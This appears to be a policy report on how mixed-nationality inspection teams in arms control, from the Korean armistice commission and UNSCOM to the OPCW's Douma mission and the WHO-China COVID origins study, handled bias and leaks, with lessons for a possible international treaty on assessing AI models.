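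Since then the dispute has shifted from who may inspect to which sites inspectors may visit. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let IAEA inspectors into them since, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the agency's board. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but had no access to other facilities, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News).

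Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible for the disruption reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV. Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi said that inspectors could return to the damaged sites only after the war had ended permanently and Iran's other conditions had been met, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The IAEA has acknowledged that the attacks created an unprecedented situation.

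The nationality of inspectors makes no difference if they never reach the site. The IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the June 2025 strikes, and it does not know what has happened to the stockpile since. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the agency says it "is not able to conclude" that Iran has not diverted declared nuclear material, which is different from finding that Iran has diverted it.

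An AI treaty would have to specify in advance how to treat such a non-finding, as it would for a deadlocked vote. Requiring training to stop until assessors find the model safe would discourage refusals more than any rule about who may join the team, but governments with leading AI companies would be less likely to agree to it.

### Sending rivals to inspect each other

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 used a simpler method, in which American inspectors visited Soviet missile sites, Soviet inspectors visited American ones, and the host country escorted them. The START treaty and later New START continued this arrangement between the United States and Russia. ElBaradei, writing in UNIDIR's journal, described such inspections as highly cooperative, with each party both inspecting and being inspected. He called the INF Treaty a watershed because its success showed the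 wider world what on-site inspection could do.

These inspections did not need balanced teams, because they did not have to produce a shared finding. American and Soviet inspectors reported to their own governments, and each government drew its own conclusion. A government therefore had little reason to fear that a foreign inspector had distorted the report it received. However, this arrangement has no neutral vote to settle a disagreement between the two governments. If American assessors called a Chinese model dangerous and Chinese assessors called it safe, a treaty that required a halt would need some other way to decide.

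Escorts could watch for unauthorised acts, but they could not stop inspectors from reporting home what they were allowed to see, since that was the inspectors' job. Each side protected its secrets by negotiating what the other could see. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a UNIDIR and VERTIC handbook on checking compliance with arms agreements, describes a usual rule of reciprocity: each party wants to intrude as much as possible on the others, but has to accept the same intrusion itself. That discouraged either side from demanding access to everything. Such a bargain would be harder to reach for AI if one country's models were clearly ahead, because equal access would reveal more to the country behind.

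A treaty can also let a state's allies join its inspection of a rival. The *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992), part of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, allows a team to include inspectors from states other than the one leading the inspection. An ally can add expertise and a second opinion, but does not reassure the inspected state about bias. For example, a French assessor on an American-led team may have some credibility with the French government but very little with the Chinese government.

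ElBaradei thought that technically competent inspectors loyal to an impartial international organisation could create more confidence than inspectors working for one or two states. He ran such an organisation, so he was not a neutral judge, but the argument is strong for agreements with many members. Brazil's government, for example, has no particular reason to believe what the United States and China report about each other's models. The two rivals themselves may trust their own inspectors more than international ones, because each knows whom its own inspectors work for.

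#### Open Skies and shared evidence

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Personnel from the observing and the observed state flew together, and any member could obtain copies of the images. A government could not quietly alter a photograph when others had the same picture, and a skewed interpretation was easier to challenge. The treaty did not keep the images secret from other members, because its purpose was to share them. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

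The test-ban treaty applies some of the same ideas to a single inspection. An inspection flight may carry up to four inspectors and two representatives of the inspected state. An observer from the requesting state can join them only if the inspected state agrees. The inspected state can keep the original photographs and receives duplicates of all measurements and photographs. It can hold back sensitive photographs unrelated to the inspection or put them under joint seal on its own territory. It can also keep part of every sample to run its own analysis if it disputes the laboratory's result.

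Duplicates would be useful for some AI evidence. If the company's government and the international body both kept a sealed record of every test score, neither could change a score later without creating a mismatch. Giving every member a copy of a working exploit would be much more dangerous than giving them an aerial photograph that can help an enemy find a tank, because the exploit is itself a weapon. Members could instead share a digital fingerprint of the exploit file, which would let them detect a later change without seeing the contents.

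#### Argentina and Brazil

In 1991 two rivals, Argentina and Brazil, created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Inspectors from each country check the other's nuclear plants on behalf of the agency. This avoids the conflict of interest in having people inspect their own country's plants, and the agency's conclusions belong to both governments.

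The arrangement protects findings against inspectors favouring their own country, and it lets each country see what the other is doing. It does little to prevent disclosure of information to the other country. It would also do little if the two governments agreed to overlook each other's violations, but the IAEA provides a check on that because it also inspects nuclear material in both countries.

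An American-Chinese version would also need outsiders if it were meant to reassure the rest of the world. Chinese assessors could examine American models and American assessors Chinese ones, while a third group repeated a random sample of the tests. Both governments would have to let their main rival's nationals handle the evidence. Argentina and Brazil accepted this for their nuclear plants, but neither was protecting a commercial lead as valuable as the one at stake in AI.

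### Sharing out places by negotiation

A treaty can also state how many places each region or bloc gets. The Chemical Weapons Convention does so for the OPCW's governing council, though not for its inspection teams. According to the text published by the OPCW, the 41 seats are divided as follows:

| Region | Seats | Of these, normally for the largest chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and other states | 10 | 5 |
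| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Alternating between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean | 1 | none |

Unless the convention says otherwise, decisions of substance need two-thirds of all members, which is 28 votes. Fourteen members can therefore block a decision by opposing it or not voting. The ten Western European and other states would need four more members to do so. The reserved seats give countries with large chemical industries, which have a lot to lose from inspections, substantial influence but not a majority. An AI council could reserve seats for leading AI countries in the same way.

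This kind of balance protects the final decision from control by one bloc. It cannot correct evidence that was distorted earlier, because council members did not see the tests. Giving them the raw material would sharply increase the number of people who could leak it. Under the convention, they instead receive an inspection report that covers the facts in general terms, while the OPCW's staff keep the detailed information. A governing council for AI could likewise receive the scores and the team's reasoning without the exploits, though it would still rely on the people who were present at the tests.

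Under the test-ban treaty, the requesting state and the inspected state may join the council's discussions of an inspection but may not vote, so neither can judge its own dispute. An AI treaty could use this rule even if it let rivals join the inspection team. American and Chinese assessors would then help collect the evidence and watch each other, while other governments decided what the evidence meant. Washington or Beijing might not, however, let other governments decide the future of its leading AI company.

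Balancing the inspectors themselves is harder, because both sides can object to the same mix of nationalities. In the Geneva test-ban talks of 1958 to 1962, American, British and Soviet negotiators discussed how to divide the staff of control posts, the stations that would monitor for nuclear explosions, among the two blocs and neutral states. Under an equal three-way split, a Soviet post with 30 staff would have 20 outsiders, any of whom Moscow might suspect of spying. But if the ten neutrals sided with the ten Soviet staff, they would outnumber the Western staff two to one, and the West might suspect them of covering up a violation.

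Neutral assessors would have the same decisive position in an AI dispute, and both rivals would have a reason to bribe or threaten them. A quota can ensure that each bloc has someone present, which makes tampering by a single bloc harder, but it cannot ensure that the neutrals are independent. The Geneva talks ended without a treaty. The partial test ban that followed in 1963 had no control posts, so its parties never tested a negotiated mix of staff.

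### Agreed rules and working inspections

Several of the most detailed nationality rules have had little or no use. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member requested a challenge inspection. The test-ban treaty is not yet in force because some of the states that must ratify it have not done so, and nobody has carried out an inspection under its rules. The treaty's drafters plainly thought that excluding interested nationals would make findings more credible, but no government has yet had to accept an unwelcome finding from such a team.

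The INF inspections and ABACC did operate, so they are stronger evidence that rivals can tolerate each other's inspectors. But a lack of reported breaches could mean that the controls worked, that nobody tried to defeat them or that somebody did so without being caught. As ElBaradei cautioned in UNIDIR's journal, an on-site inspection can show only that nothing irregular appears to be happening at one place and time, and Iraq's earlier nuclear activities had exposed the limits of the IAEA's system. Treaty texts show what states were willing to accept, but learning how inspectors of different nationalities behave under pressure requires studying teams that did the work, such as UNSCOM and UNMOVIC, the UN commissions that inspected Iraq.

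## Case histories of mixed-nationality teams

### Korea: two members from each side

The armistice that ended the fighting in Korea in July 1953 banned both sides from bringing in extra troops or new kinds of weapons. A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to check that they obeyed. The American-led United Nations Command nominated two of its four members, Sweden and Switzerland, and North Korea and China nominated the other two, Poland and Czechoslovakia (Jonsson 2006, *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*). The armistice defined a neutral nation as one whose combat forces had not joined the war, so Poland and Czechoslovakia qualified even though they were Soviet allies.

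The drafters applied the same balance at every level. Each of the commission's 20 inspection teams in Korea had four officers, two from each side's nominees. Nobody could settle a dispute between the two sides, whereas in the earlier example of six AI assessors, the French and Brazilian members could settle one between the Americans and the Chinese.

The governments also prepared their people very differently. Czechoslovakia's defence ministry set up a secret army unit, codenamed "9999", to prepare its team, according to The Korea Times (2013). Poland and Czechoslovakia each sent about 300 people, while Switzerland sent 96 and Sweden 75, partly because the two larger teams wanted to run their own supplies and communications.

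The inspectors saw very little in the North. They had to give two hours' notice before inspecting and could not look at original documents. At the railway station in Manpo they checked about four trains a week, and the cargo always matched what North Korea had declared. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, described taking a party of about 30 to inspect the station at Sinuiju, where they found boxes of apples. Inspectors had better access in the South until April 1954, when similar restrictions began there. Each side had five official ports of entry, each with a permanent team. Grafström thought effective control would need at least a hundred inspection sites.

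When the commission did investigate, it often could not agree on a report. In October 1953 the United Nations Command asked it to visit Uiju airfield, because intelligence suggested that North Korea had smuggled in crated jet fighters. The Polish and Czechoslovak members questioned how this could be possible and at first refused to send a team. The team that eventually went found no crates. The Swiss member then asked for the airfield's log to find out whether the fighters based there had arrived before the armistice, but the base commander refused. The Czechoslovaks proposed a joint report saying that the aircraft had been there during the war. Sweden and Switzerland would not sign it, so the commission reported nothing.

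This deadlock helped whichever side was breaking the rules, and most accounts hold that North Korea was rearming faster. The strategist Fred Iklé, quoted by Jonsson, complained that the commission could do nothing about the northern build-up but "inhibited the US response". On 31 May 1956 the United Nations Command suspended inspections in the South, blaming North Korean violations and Polish and Czechoslovak obstruction. By 12 June every team had withdrawn to the commission's headquarters at Panmunjom. A year later the Command also dropped the ban on new weapons.

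The two-two split explains only part of this failure. A neutral fifth member could have broken the deadlock over Uiju, but at Sinuiju he would have seen the same apples as the other members.

Hańderek (2025), in *The activities of Polish military intelligence*, uses Polish and American archives to show that Polish officers also spied in South Korea under the commission's cover between 1953 and 1956. He argues that the spying had a real effect on the military and political situation, and that South Korea and the United States used it to curb the commission. A government that already dislikes a team can therefore use one member's espionage as a reason to exclude the other members.

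Suspicion also made the governments less open with the commission. *Deaths of Polish communist officers in Korea* (Hańderek, 2026) describes the crash of an American military plane that killed three Polish members in November 1955. The head of the Polish mission discussed the compensation claim with his Chinese and North Korean "friends". The Americans publicly blamed the weather and did not disclose that the 22-year-old pilot was inexperienced, because they expected communist members to exploit any mistake.

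### Vietnam: a neutral member with the deciding vote

The governments that met in Geneva in 1954 to end France's war in Indochina gave the new International Commission for Supervision and Control in Vietnam three members, which avoided an even split. The members were Canada for the West, Poland for the Soviet bloc and India as the neutral chair. A majority could decide most questions, but decisions on the gravest violations had to be unanimous. If the members could not agree, they were to send majority and minority reports to the governments behind the agreement.

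The commission had fourteen permanent inspection groups and some mobile ones. Their most sensitive early task was to check that civilians could move freely between North and South, because many Catholics wanted to leave the North and local officials were stopping them. *Working with the Enemy* (Słowiak, 2015), which used Polish foreign ministry archives, found that the Polish delegates rarely refused an inspection outright. Instead, they raised procedural questions until the local authorities had had time to prepare. The Canadians then urged the Indian delegate to insist on a quick visit. When he did, the Poles generally gave way, because they did not want to be seen opposing the majority.

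Adding a third member solved a problem that had paralysed the Korean commission, but it also gave India the deciding vote. Canada and Poland both arrived planning to win over the Indians. Sherwood Lett, the Canadian representative, wrote that Polish moves had become easy to predict and that the Indian attitude worried him more. India's own interests also changed. After its 1962 war with China, it came to see a united Vietnam, even a communist one, as a hedge against Beijing, according to Policy Magazine's *The Quiet Canadians*. Drafters who give France or Brazil the deciding vote on an AI team cannot assume that either will be as neutral eight years later as when it joined.

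Słowiak's archives also show that Poland sent some of its officers home for signing "politically incorrect reports". Their government had given many of them lower ranks than their counterparts, so a Polish captain might face a Canadian major and an Indian colonel, and he tended to defer to them. Few of the Poles spoke English or French. The earlier calculations assumed that seconded assessors always vote as instructed. These officers did not, but their government could replace them. An AI body could make that harder by giving assessors fixed terms that no government can cut short.

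A ban on taking instructions would probably have changed little. Kieć writes in *Rola PRL w Międzynarodowej Komisji Nadzoru i Kontroli w Wietnamie* that the Polish delegation followed guidelines from Moscow. Słowiak found no sign that its ambassador, Przemysław Ogrodziński, had to clear most of his decisions with anyone. Both accounts can be true, because an ambassador who shares his government's aims does not need daily orders.

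As the war grew, the Polish and Canadian delegations each protected their allies by claiming ignorance. Polish officers said they could not tell which country had made the guns and ammunition in communist weapons caches, and Canadian officers said that jets flying north were too high to identify as American. Each delegation could see what the other was doing but could hardly prove that the other's officers had recognised a gun or an aircraft. An AI assessor could do the same by calling a test run with an unwelcome result ambiguous, unless the body had fixed in advance what counted as success.

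The commission's members also disagreed in their public findings. In June 1962 India and Canada reported that North Vietnam was supporting armed attacks on the South, and also criticised South Vietnam for accepting American military aid. Poland dissented. In February 1965 India and Poland reported on the American and South Vietnamese bombing of the North, and Canada added its own statement blaming northern aggression. Readers could see who disagreed and why, which the Korean commission had not made clear after Uiju.

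Both bloc members seem to have helped their friends with information. Lett suspected that Ogrodziński, or someone who shared his views, was advising the North Vietnamese government, and Słowiak says that the Polish archives support his suspicion. NZPA-Reuter's *I.C.C. Canadians Allegedly Spied* reports that in May 1967 Gerald Clark of the *Montreal Star* accused Canadian officers of acting as informants for American intelligence agencies. Timothy Sayle later studied the declassified records, which "confirm old assumptions" about Canadian intelligence work in Vietnam in the 1950s and 1960s, according to the abstract of his research note in Canada Declassified's *Canadian Intelligence Activities in Vietnam*. The released files include one from March 1962 on the Canadian delegation's intelligence gathering and, according to Canada Declassified's *Indochina (CDVN)*, papers from December 1961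 about sharing reports with Britain.

Mutual observation did not prevent any of this, and friendship made little difference. Polish and Canadian officers watched films and drank together after work for years, but they continued to support their own sides on duty.

### UNSCOM: experts on loan

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy them. Its executive chairman was first Rolf Ekéus, a Swede, and then Richard Butler, an Australian. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and paid them. Western countries supplied much of the staff and most of the intelligence.

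Formally, UNSCOM could go anywhere in Iraq. No commission in Korea or Vietnam had had such freedom of movement. Iraq constantly obstructed the inspectors and eventually won special procedures for "presidential" sites, but they still saw a great deal. In *Misunderestimated Arms Control*, Hatt (2001), a British defence official who had served as an UNSCOM commissioner, gives British government figures for the results. By that count, UNSCOM destroyed or made harmless 48 Scud missiles, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and 3,000 tonnes of the chemicals used to make them.

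#### Iraq expels the Americans

In November 1997 Iraq expelled six American inspectors, claiming that the United States dominated the commission. Most of the 100 or so UNSCOM staff in Baghdad left as well. Russia arranged for the team to return about a week later. IPS's *U.N. Seeks Diversity for Weapons Monitors in Iraq* (1997) reports that 77 people went back, including four Americans, and that Butler attributed the lower number to normal rotation. He had called the Iraqi complaint "distasteful and wrong" but was soon discussing a wider mix of nationalities, which delighted Iraq's ambassador.

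Pulling out most of the team denied Iraq the inspections without Americans that it had asked for, but it also left Iraq with hardly any inspectors for a week. An AI treaty could likewise require the whole team to withdraw if a state excludes one nationality, but only if the company also had to pause its training until the team returned.

#### American intelligence

Iraq's accusation had some substance. In January 1999 *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence on Iraq. In March the *Post* reported that American agents had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the commission's remote monitoring system, without telling UNSCOM, and had listened to Iraqi military communications. American officials said their support for UNSCOM had served its mission of disarming Iraq. In a footnote, Hatt, whose government was Washington's closest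 partner on the issue, calls the allegations "a great destroyer of international confidence".

If the March report is right, the eavesdropping was both an unauthorised act and a means of disclosure. The problem was the equipment itself rather than a disloyal inspector copying a file. Colleagues of other nationalities could watch an American install a camera without knowing what else was in the box. An AI team would face a similar risk if one government supplied its test computers, and would need specialists from several countries to inspect the machines before use.

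Some information also reached governments by more ordinary means. *Enforcing WMD Treaties* (Rosenberg, 2004) cites a *New York Times* investigation in which officials described American intelligence as almost blind after the inspectors left Iraq in 1998. One compared their departure to losing "GPS guidance". This shows how valuable the inspectors' work was to one member state, but it does not prove that they leaked, because UNSCOM had a legitimate duty to report to the Security Council.

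Governments could also influence the finding through the information they supplied. Sellström, a former UNSCOM chief inspector, writes in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* that Western intelligence agencies lost their objectivity because their governments wanted to remove Saddam Hussein, and that they fed UNSCOM "never-ending stories of non-compliance". This is a common-cause failure, because inspectors from ten countries would not correct one another's errors if they all relied on the same biased tip. AI assessors could have the same problem if a single intelligence agency told them which hidden abilities to look for.

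#### The case for secondment

UNSCOM could not easily have refused to borrow staff from governments, because the UN had no weapons designers of its own, as governments did, and had to start work within weeks. Hatt says that military inspectors knew how to turn an agent into a weapon, and that analysts who kept in touch with their old agencies could obtain new information. Free staff also mattered because UNSCOM, by his account, was constantly short of money and more than once sent "begging bowls" to governments.

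It is harder to say how much this expertise uncovered. Rosenberg cites a letter from an Iraqi official, written in 1995 and found after the 2003 invasion, that listed the weapons activities Iraq had hidden. By 1998 UNSCOM had found and destroyed every item on it. But Hans Blix, who later ran UNSCOM's successor, said in an interview for Arms Control Today's *Verifying Arms Control Agreements* that UNSCOM "hardly ever stumbled upon something" that was really concealed. He said it had destroyed most of the weapons by the end of 1994 after Iraq declared them or their sites. Still, Iraq's declarations grew from three pages to more than ten thousand, according to Sellström, and Iraq seems unlikely to have volunteered so much to people who could not tell when an answer was wrong.

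Hatt wanted to keep the experts but recommended that the international body employ and pay inspectors and intelligence analysts itself, so that they would know whom they worked for. He also advised its leaders to allow for the possibility that analysts might still be loyal to their own countries.

#### What UNMOVIC changed

UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and never returned. A year later the Security Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which Blix led. Rosenberg describes how its organisation differed:

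| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid inspectors | Mostly their governments | The UN |
| Length of service | Separate, short-term team for each mission | Single resident team with longer terms |
| Who received mission reports | The executive chairman | The chief inspector for the field and, in practice, all team members, before the chairman |
| Preparation | Much learning on the job | Compulsory basic and specialised training |

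UN contracts brought inspectors under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which bans government instructions and influence. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar ban. At its peak, UNMOVIC had about 120 inspectors and 65 support staff from some 60 countries. Letting every team member read a mission report before it reached the chairman is an easy way to protect the finding, since anyone who had been there could object to a distortion, but it also means that more people know everything in the report.

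UNMOVIC inspected Iraq for less than four months, from November 2002 to March 2003, and resisted strong pressure over its findings. The American and British governments insisted that Iraq had illegal weapons, but UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that "not accounted for" did not mean "existing". His inspectors checked the intelligence that governments gave them. They visited many sites that intelligence agencies had suggested and found something at only three, none of it related to weapons of mass destruction. American teams that searched Iraq after the invasion found no stocks of such weapons either.

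No scandal comparable to the eavesdropping reports emerged from UNMOVIC. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the reforms protected secrecy, because inspectors had little time in the field and found few secrets worth stealing. Inspectors on UN salaries could also still talk to their former ministries after their contracts ended. The reforms probably helped the inspectors' findings more than they protected secrecy.

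### Douma: a dispute inside the OPCW

On 7 April 2018 an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a rebel-held town in Syria. The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, sent a fact-finding mission. The OPCW's director-general chose the mission's members from the organisation's staff. Their task was to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not to identify who.

The OPCW team reached the site two weeks after the attack, by which time the Syrian government and its Russian allies controlled the town. It took samples, interviewed witnesses and examined two gas cylinders, one on a roof terrace and one on a bed below a hole in a roof. It could not examine the dead, who had already been buried. In March 2019 the OPCW concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and that the chemical was probably chlorine.

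In May 2019 a group of British academics published online a dissenting internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector and engineer. He thought the cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would suggest that the rebels had staged the scene. WikiLeaks then published further internal documents, including a June 2018 email in which another inspector, Brendan Whelan, protested that managers had edited a draft report in a way that misrepresented the evidence.

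The dissenters accused the organisation of suppressing inconvenient science. They said the samples contained only low levels of the relevant chlorine compounds, that toxicologists had doubted whether chlorine could explain the victims' symptoms, and that managers excluded most of the people who had been to Douma from work on the final report. The journalist Jonathan Steele reported Whelan's claim that American officials had met team members during the drafting and told them the Syrian government was responsible.

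The OPCW says that Henderson and Whelan had incomplete information and refused to accept that they were wrong. Director-General Fernando Arias said they were not whistle-blowers. An inquiry the OPCW published in February 2020 found that both had deliberately breached their duty of confidentiality. According to the inquiry, Henderson was never a member of the fact-finding mission and had only a minor supporting role, while Whelan left the OPCW in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis. The OPCW also said that Henderson's assessment concerned who was responsible, which was outside the mission's task. Three outside experts who studied the cylinders for the final report thought the damage was consistent with a fall from the air.

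Later evidence favours the OPCW on the central question. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team, which did have authority to assign blame, considered and rejected the theory that the attack was staged. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team could name. Critics replied that the OPCW was defending itself. After the Syrian government fell, AFP reported in January 2025 that medical staff who had denied the attack said officials had forced them to.

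These inspectors did disclose confidential information, but they said they were trying to correct a skewed finding, whereas the earlier leaks served governments. Neither inspector came from Syria, Russia or the United States, so no rule about interested nationals would have excluded them. Sellström describes a different kind of bias in earlier Syrian investigations by a joint OPCW-UN team, in which some investigators thought the guilty party was obvious and "refused to consider alternative scenarios". Professional conviction can distort a finding as much as loyalty to a country can, and it can also lead someone to break secrecy.

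The OPCW could have given the dissenters less reason to leak by publishing their objections with its answers. The Vietnam commission did this routinely. An AI body could attach a minority opinion to each finding and keep the hazardous details in a sealed annex. This would weaken its authority somewhat, since companies and governments would quote the minority whenever it suited them. But the Douma objections became public anyway, without the answers, and Russia and Syria used them for years.

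### The joint study of the origins of SARS-CoV-2

In May 2020 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked it to help find the source of the virus that causes COVID-19. WHO negotiated a joint study with China, where doctors had identified the first cases. Each side supplied 17 experts, and China had to approve the international ones. The equal split did not address a conflict of interest on the international side. The only independent expert from an American institution was Peter Daszak, whose organisation had passed American research money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a laboratory that some people suspected of leaking the virus.

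The inspected country therefore supplied half the team, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention would have barred its nationals from serving. In Korea, each side had to find a friendly third country instead of using its own nationals.

The international experts spent four weeks in China in January and February 2021, the first two in quarantine. They visited the market linked to many early cases and spent a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Chinese scientists had done most of the underlying work before the visit. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said the team asked for the raw data on 174 patients who fell ill in December 2019 and received only a summary. Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side, answered that both halves of the team had seen the same data, but that Chinese law prevented the visitors from copying some of it or taking it abroad. Daszak defended the visit, saying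 the team had obtained important new information.

In March 2021 the joint team judged it "likely to very likely" that the virus had reached people through an intermediate animal, and "extremely unlikely" that it had come from a laboratory. On the day the report came out, WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the team had found it hard to get raw data and that the laboratory theory needed more investigation. Fourteen governments, including the United States, Britain and Japan, complained that the experts had lacked access to complete, original data and samples.

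Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international experts, told a Danish television documentary in August 2021 that his Chinese counterparts had not wanted the report to mention a laboratory leak at all. He said they eventually accepted a mention on condition that the report did not recommend specific studies of that theory. His account suggests that the finding was at least partly negotiated, though that does not make it wrong. In June 2025 a new WHO advisory group said that most of the available evidence pointed to animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not supplied the information it needed.

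Of the three harms, only a skewed finding seems to have been a serious problem here. China prevented disclosure by withholding the data, which made the finding less credible. A company might similarly give AI assessors a table of scores but no transcripts. Six assessors of four nationalities could then agree on a conclusion that none of them could check. The transcripts would be safer if a few assessors read them on the company's premises and took no copies, which is close to what Liang said had happened in China. This arrangement would be convincing only if the assessors chose which records to read and confirmed afterwards that they had seen them.

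The equal split also gave each side a veto over the wording. The team could have published two assessments where its halves disagreed, as Canada, India and Poland had done. Governments would then have learned more about what the experts thought, though less about what they could agree on.

### Leaks that never happened

These cases became well known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often mixed teams fail. UNMOVIC and the IAEA carried out about 1,000 inspections in Iraq in 2002 and 2003, and hardly anyone has written about the routine ones after which inspectors kept what they saw confidential. There is also no record when an inspector decides not to sell a secret because a colleague would notice.

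Historians also miss undiscovered leaks. Hańderek's study of Polish spying appeared about 70 years after the events, and Sayle's work on the Canadians depended on records that stayed secret for decades. Poland's archives opened after communism collapsed, but countries whose archives remain closed may look more trustworthy than they were.

The cases also offer few comparisons with teams from a single country. The closest comparison is Iraq, where the American-led search after the 2003 invasion reached a conclusion that embarrassed its own government, so a national team can evidently be honest. Blix still thought the team's reports would be more credible internationally if international inspectors examined them. Nobody compared the two kinds of team under the same conditions to see which leaked more or judged better.

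## How multinational inspectors have handled weapons secrets

Inspectors who want to know whether a country has designed a nuclear bomb sometimes have to look at the design. Those who understand it go home knowing something about how to build a bomb. An AI assessor who reads a model's instructions for making a biological weapon likewise takes dangerous knowledge home. The IAEA faced this problem in South Africa, Iraq and Libya between 1991 and 2004. In each country, only a few people saw the most dangerous material, and they were allowed to see it partly because of their nationality.

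Robert Kelley, an American nuclear weapons engineer, took part in all three investigations. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023) gives the fullest account of who saw what. Kelley was often one of the few people allowed to look, so he is well placed to give this account but not neutral. The IAEA has lost many of the files that could confirm or correct his memory.

### Why nationality mattered

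The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promise not to help any other state make nuclear weapons, and the treaty's other members promise not to seek or receive such help. The IAEA recruits inspectors from more than 100 states without nuclear weapons, and its statute, according to Kelley, forbids it to spread weapon designs. If an inspector from one of those states studied a bomb blueprint at work, the agency would be spreading weapon knowledge, which it exists to prevent.

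The IAEA also issued no security clearances of its own, so an inspector needed both the right nationality and a clearance for nuclear weapons information from his own government. The restriction makes sense because a French or American weapons engineer who sees another country's crude first bomb learns little that his government does not already know.

For other secrets, the agency drew on a wider group of states. Most of its experts on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, came from Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. Germany and the Netherlands have no nuclear weapons, but they owned centrifuge technology jointly with Britain. In practice, a state's nationals could examine a secret if the state already had it.

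### South Africa: one qualified inspector

In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and secretly dismantled them. He invited the IAEA to check, and teams of about 12 people made three main visits between April and August. Most team members measured uranium and studied production records, which inspectors of any nationality could do. Kelley (2020) writes in *The former South African nuclear weapon programme* that he was the only IAEA employee with the nationality and clearance needed to examine the weapon designs. The weapons investigation took about 30 person-days in the field.

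Nobody at the agency could check Kelley's reading of the designs, but the uranium accounts partly made up for this. If the amount South Africa had produced matched the amount it now declared, it had no spare uranium for a hidden bomb, whatever the drawings showed. Kelley's colleagues could check that calculation without learning how a bomb works. Other states had to trust Kelley on the rest, and indirectly trust the US government's decision to clear him.

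The IAEA tried to keep the detailed findings from every government, including the American one. Ambassadors encouraged team members to share what they had learned, sometimes over expensive dinners. Kelley sent the American ambassador a short note saying the visits were going well, and the US mission returned it with a reminder that no correspondence was allowed.

The agency kept all the records in Vienna, and no government had a second set. When people looked for them in 2004, they found almost none. Some files turned up in 2008, but a clerk destroyed them the following year. Keeping everything in one place had reduced the number of people who could leak the evidence, but it also left nobody able to re-examine the finding later.

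### Iraq: secrets in many hands

The IAEA's "Action Team" for Iraq sent its findings, daily reports and photographs to UNSCOM in New York, which routinely passed them to the five permanent members of the Security Council. Those members are also the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The records were kept more safely than the South African ones, but every permanent member learned what the inspectors had found.

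The Action Team depended on the United States for most of its early weapons expertise. Washington considered sending its Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which had several hundred people on call, but that group was too large and too American to be credible so soon after an American-led war. Still, Americans made up about 90 per cent of the inspectors who raided two Iraqi office buildings for nuclear documents in September 1991. The inspectors found two progress reports on the weapon programme, and these reports guided inspections for years.

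Clearances did not stop careless disclosure. The United States gave the inspectors maps that they were not to show to Iraqi officials, but some showed them anyway. The Iraqis adopted the American building numbers from the maps. When documents using Iraq's own numbers emerged, Iraq refused to say which buildings those numbers referred to, and the inspectors often could not work it out. Some UNSCOM inspectors also showed the Iraqis secret aerial photographs to speed things up.

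Interpreters were another weakness. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the nuclear weapon programme, defected to Jordan. When UNSCOM came to interview him, he recognised its contract interpreter and demanded that the man leave, saying "He works for me!" If Kamel was right, the Iraqi government had a source inside UNSCOM whose job required no weapons clearance.

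The worst disclosure in Kelley's account came from the US government, which was entitled to have the information. A US Army office published documents that American forces had captured after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, including an unredacted draft of a declaration Iraq had written in 1996, which contained information on bomb design. The IAEA asked the US government to take the draft down, but nobody knows how many people had copied it. Kelley dates the release to 2003, although the *New York Times* article he cites about it appeared in November 2006.

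### Iraq's declaration of December 2002

In December 2002, Iraq gave the UN a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes. The dispute over it concerned which governments, rather than which inspectors, could see it. On 6 December all 15 members of the Security Council agreed to wait seven to ten days while UN experts removed anything that could help someone make a nuclear weapon. Preston (2002) reported in *The New York Times* that Secretary of State Colin Powell and national security adviser Condoleezza Rice decided late that day not to wait.

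The United States won over the other four permanent members. According to UN News' *Security Council decides to release Iraqi arms declaration to some members* (2002), Colombia, which held the Council's presidency, released the full text late on Sunday to members "with the expertise to assess the risks of proliferation". Colombia itself did not qualify because it was an elected member.

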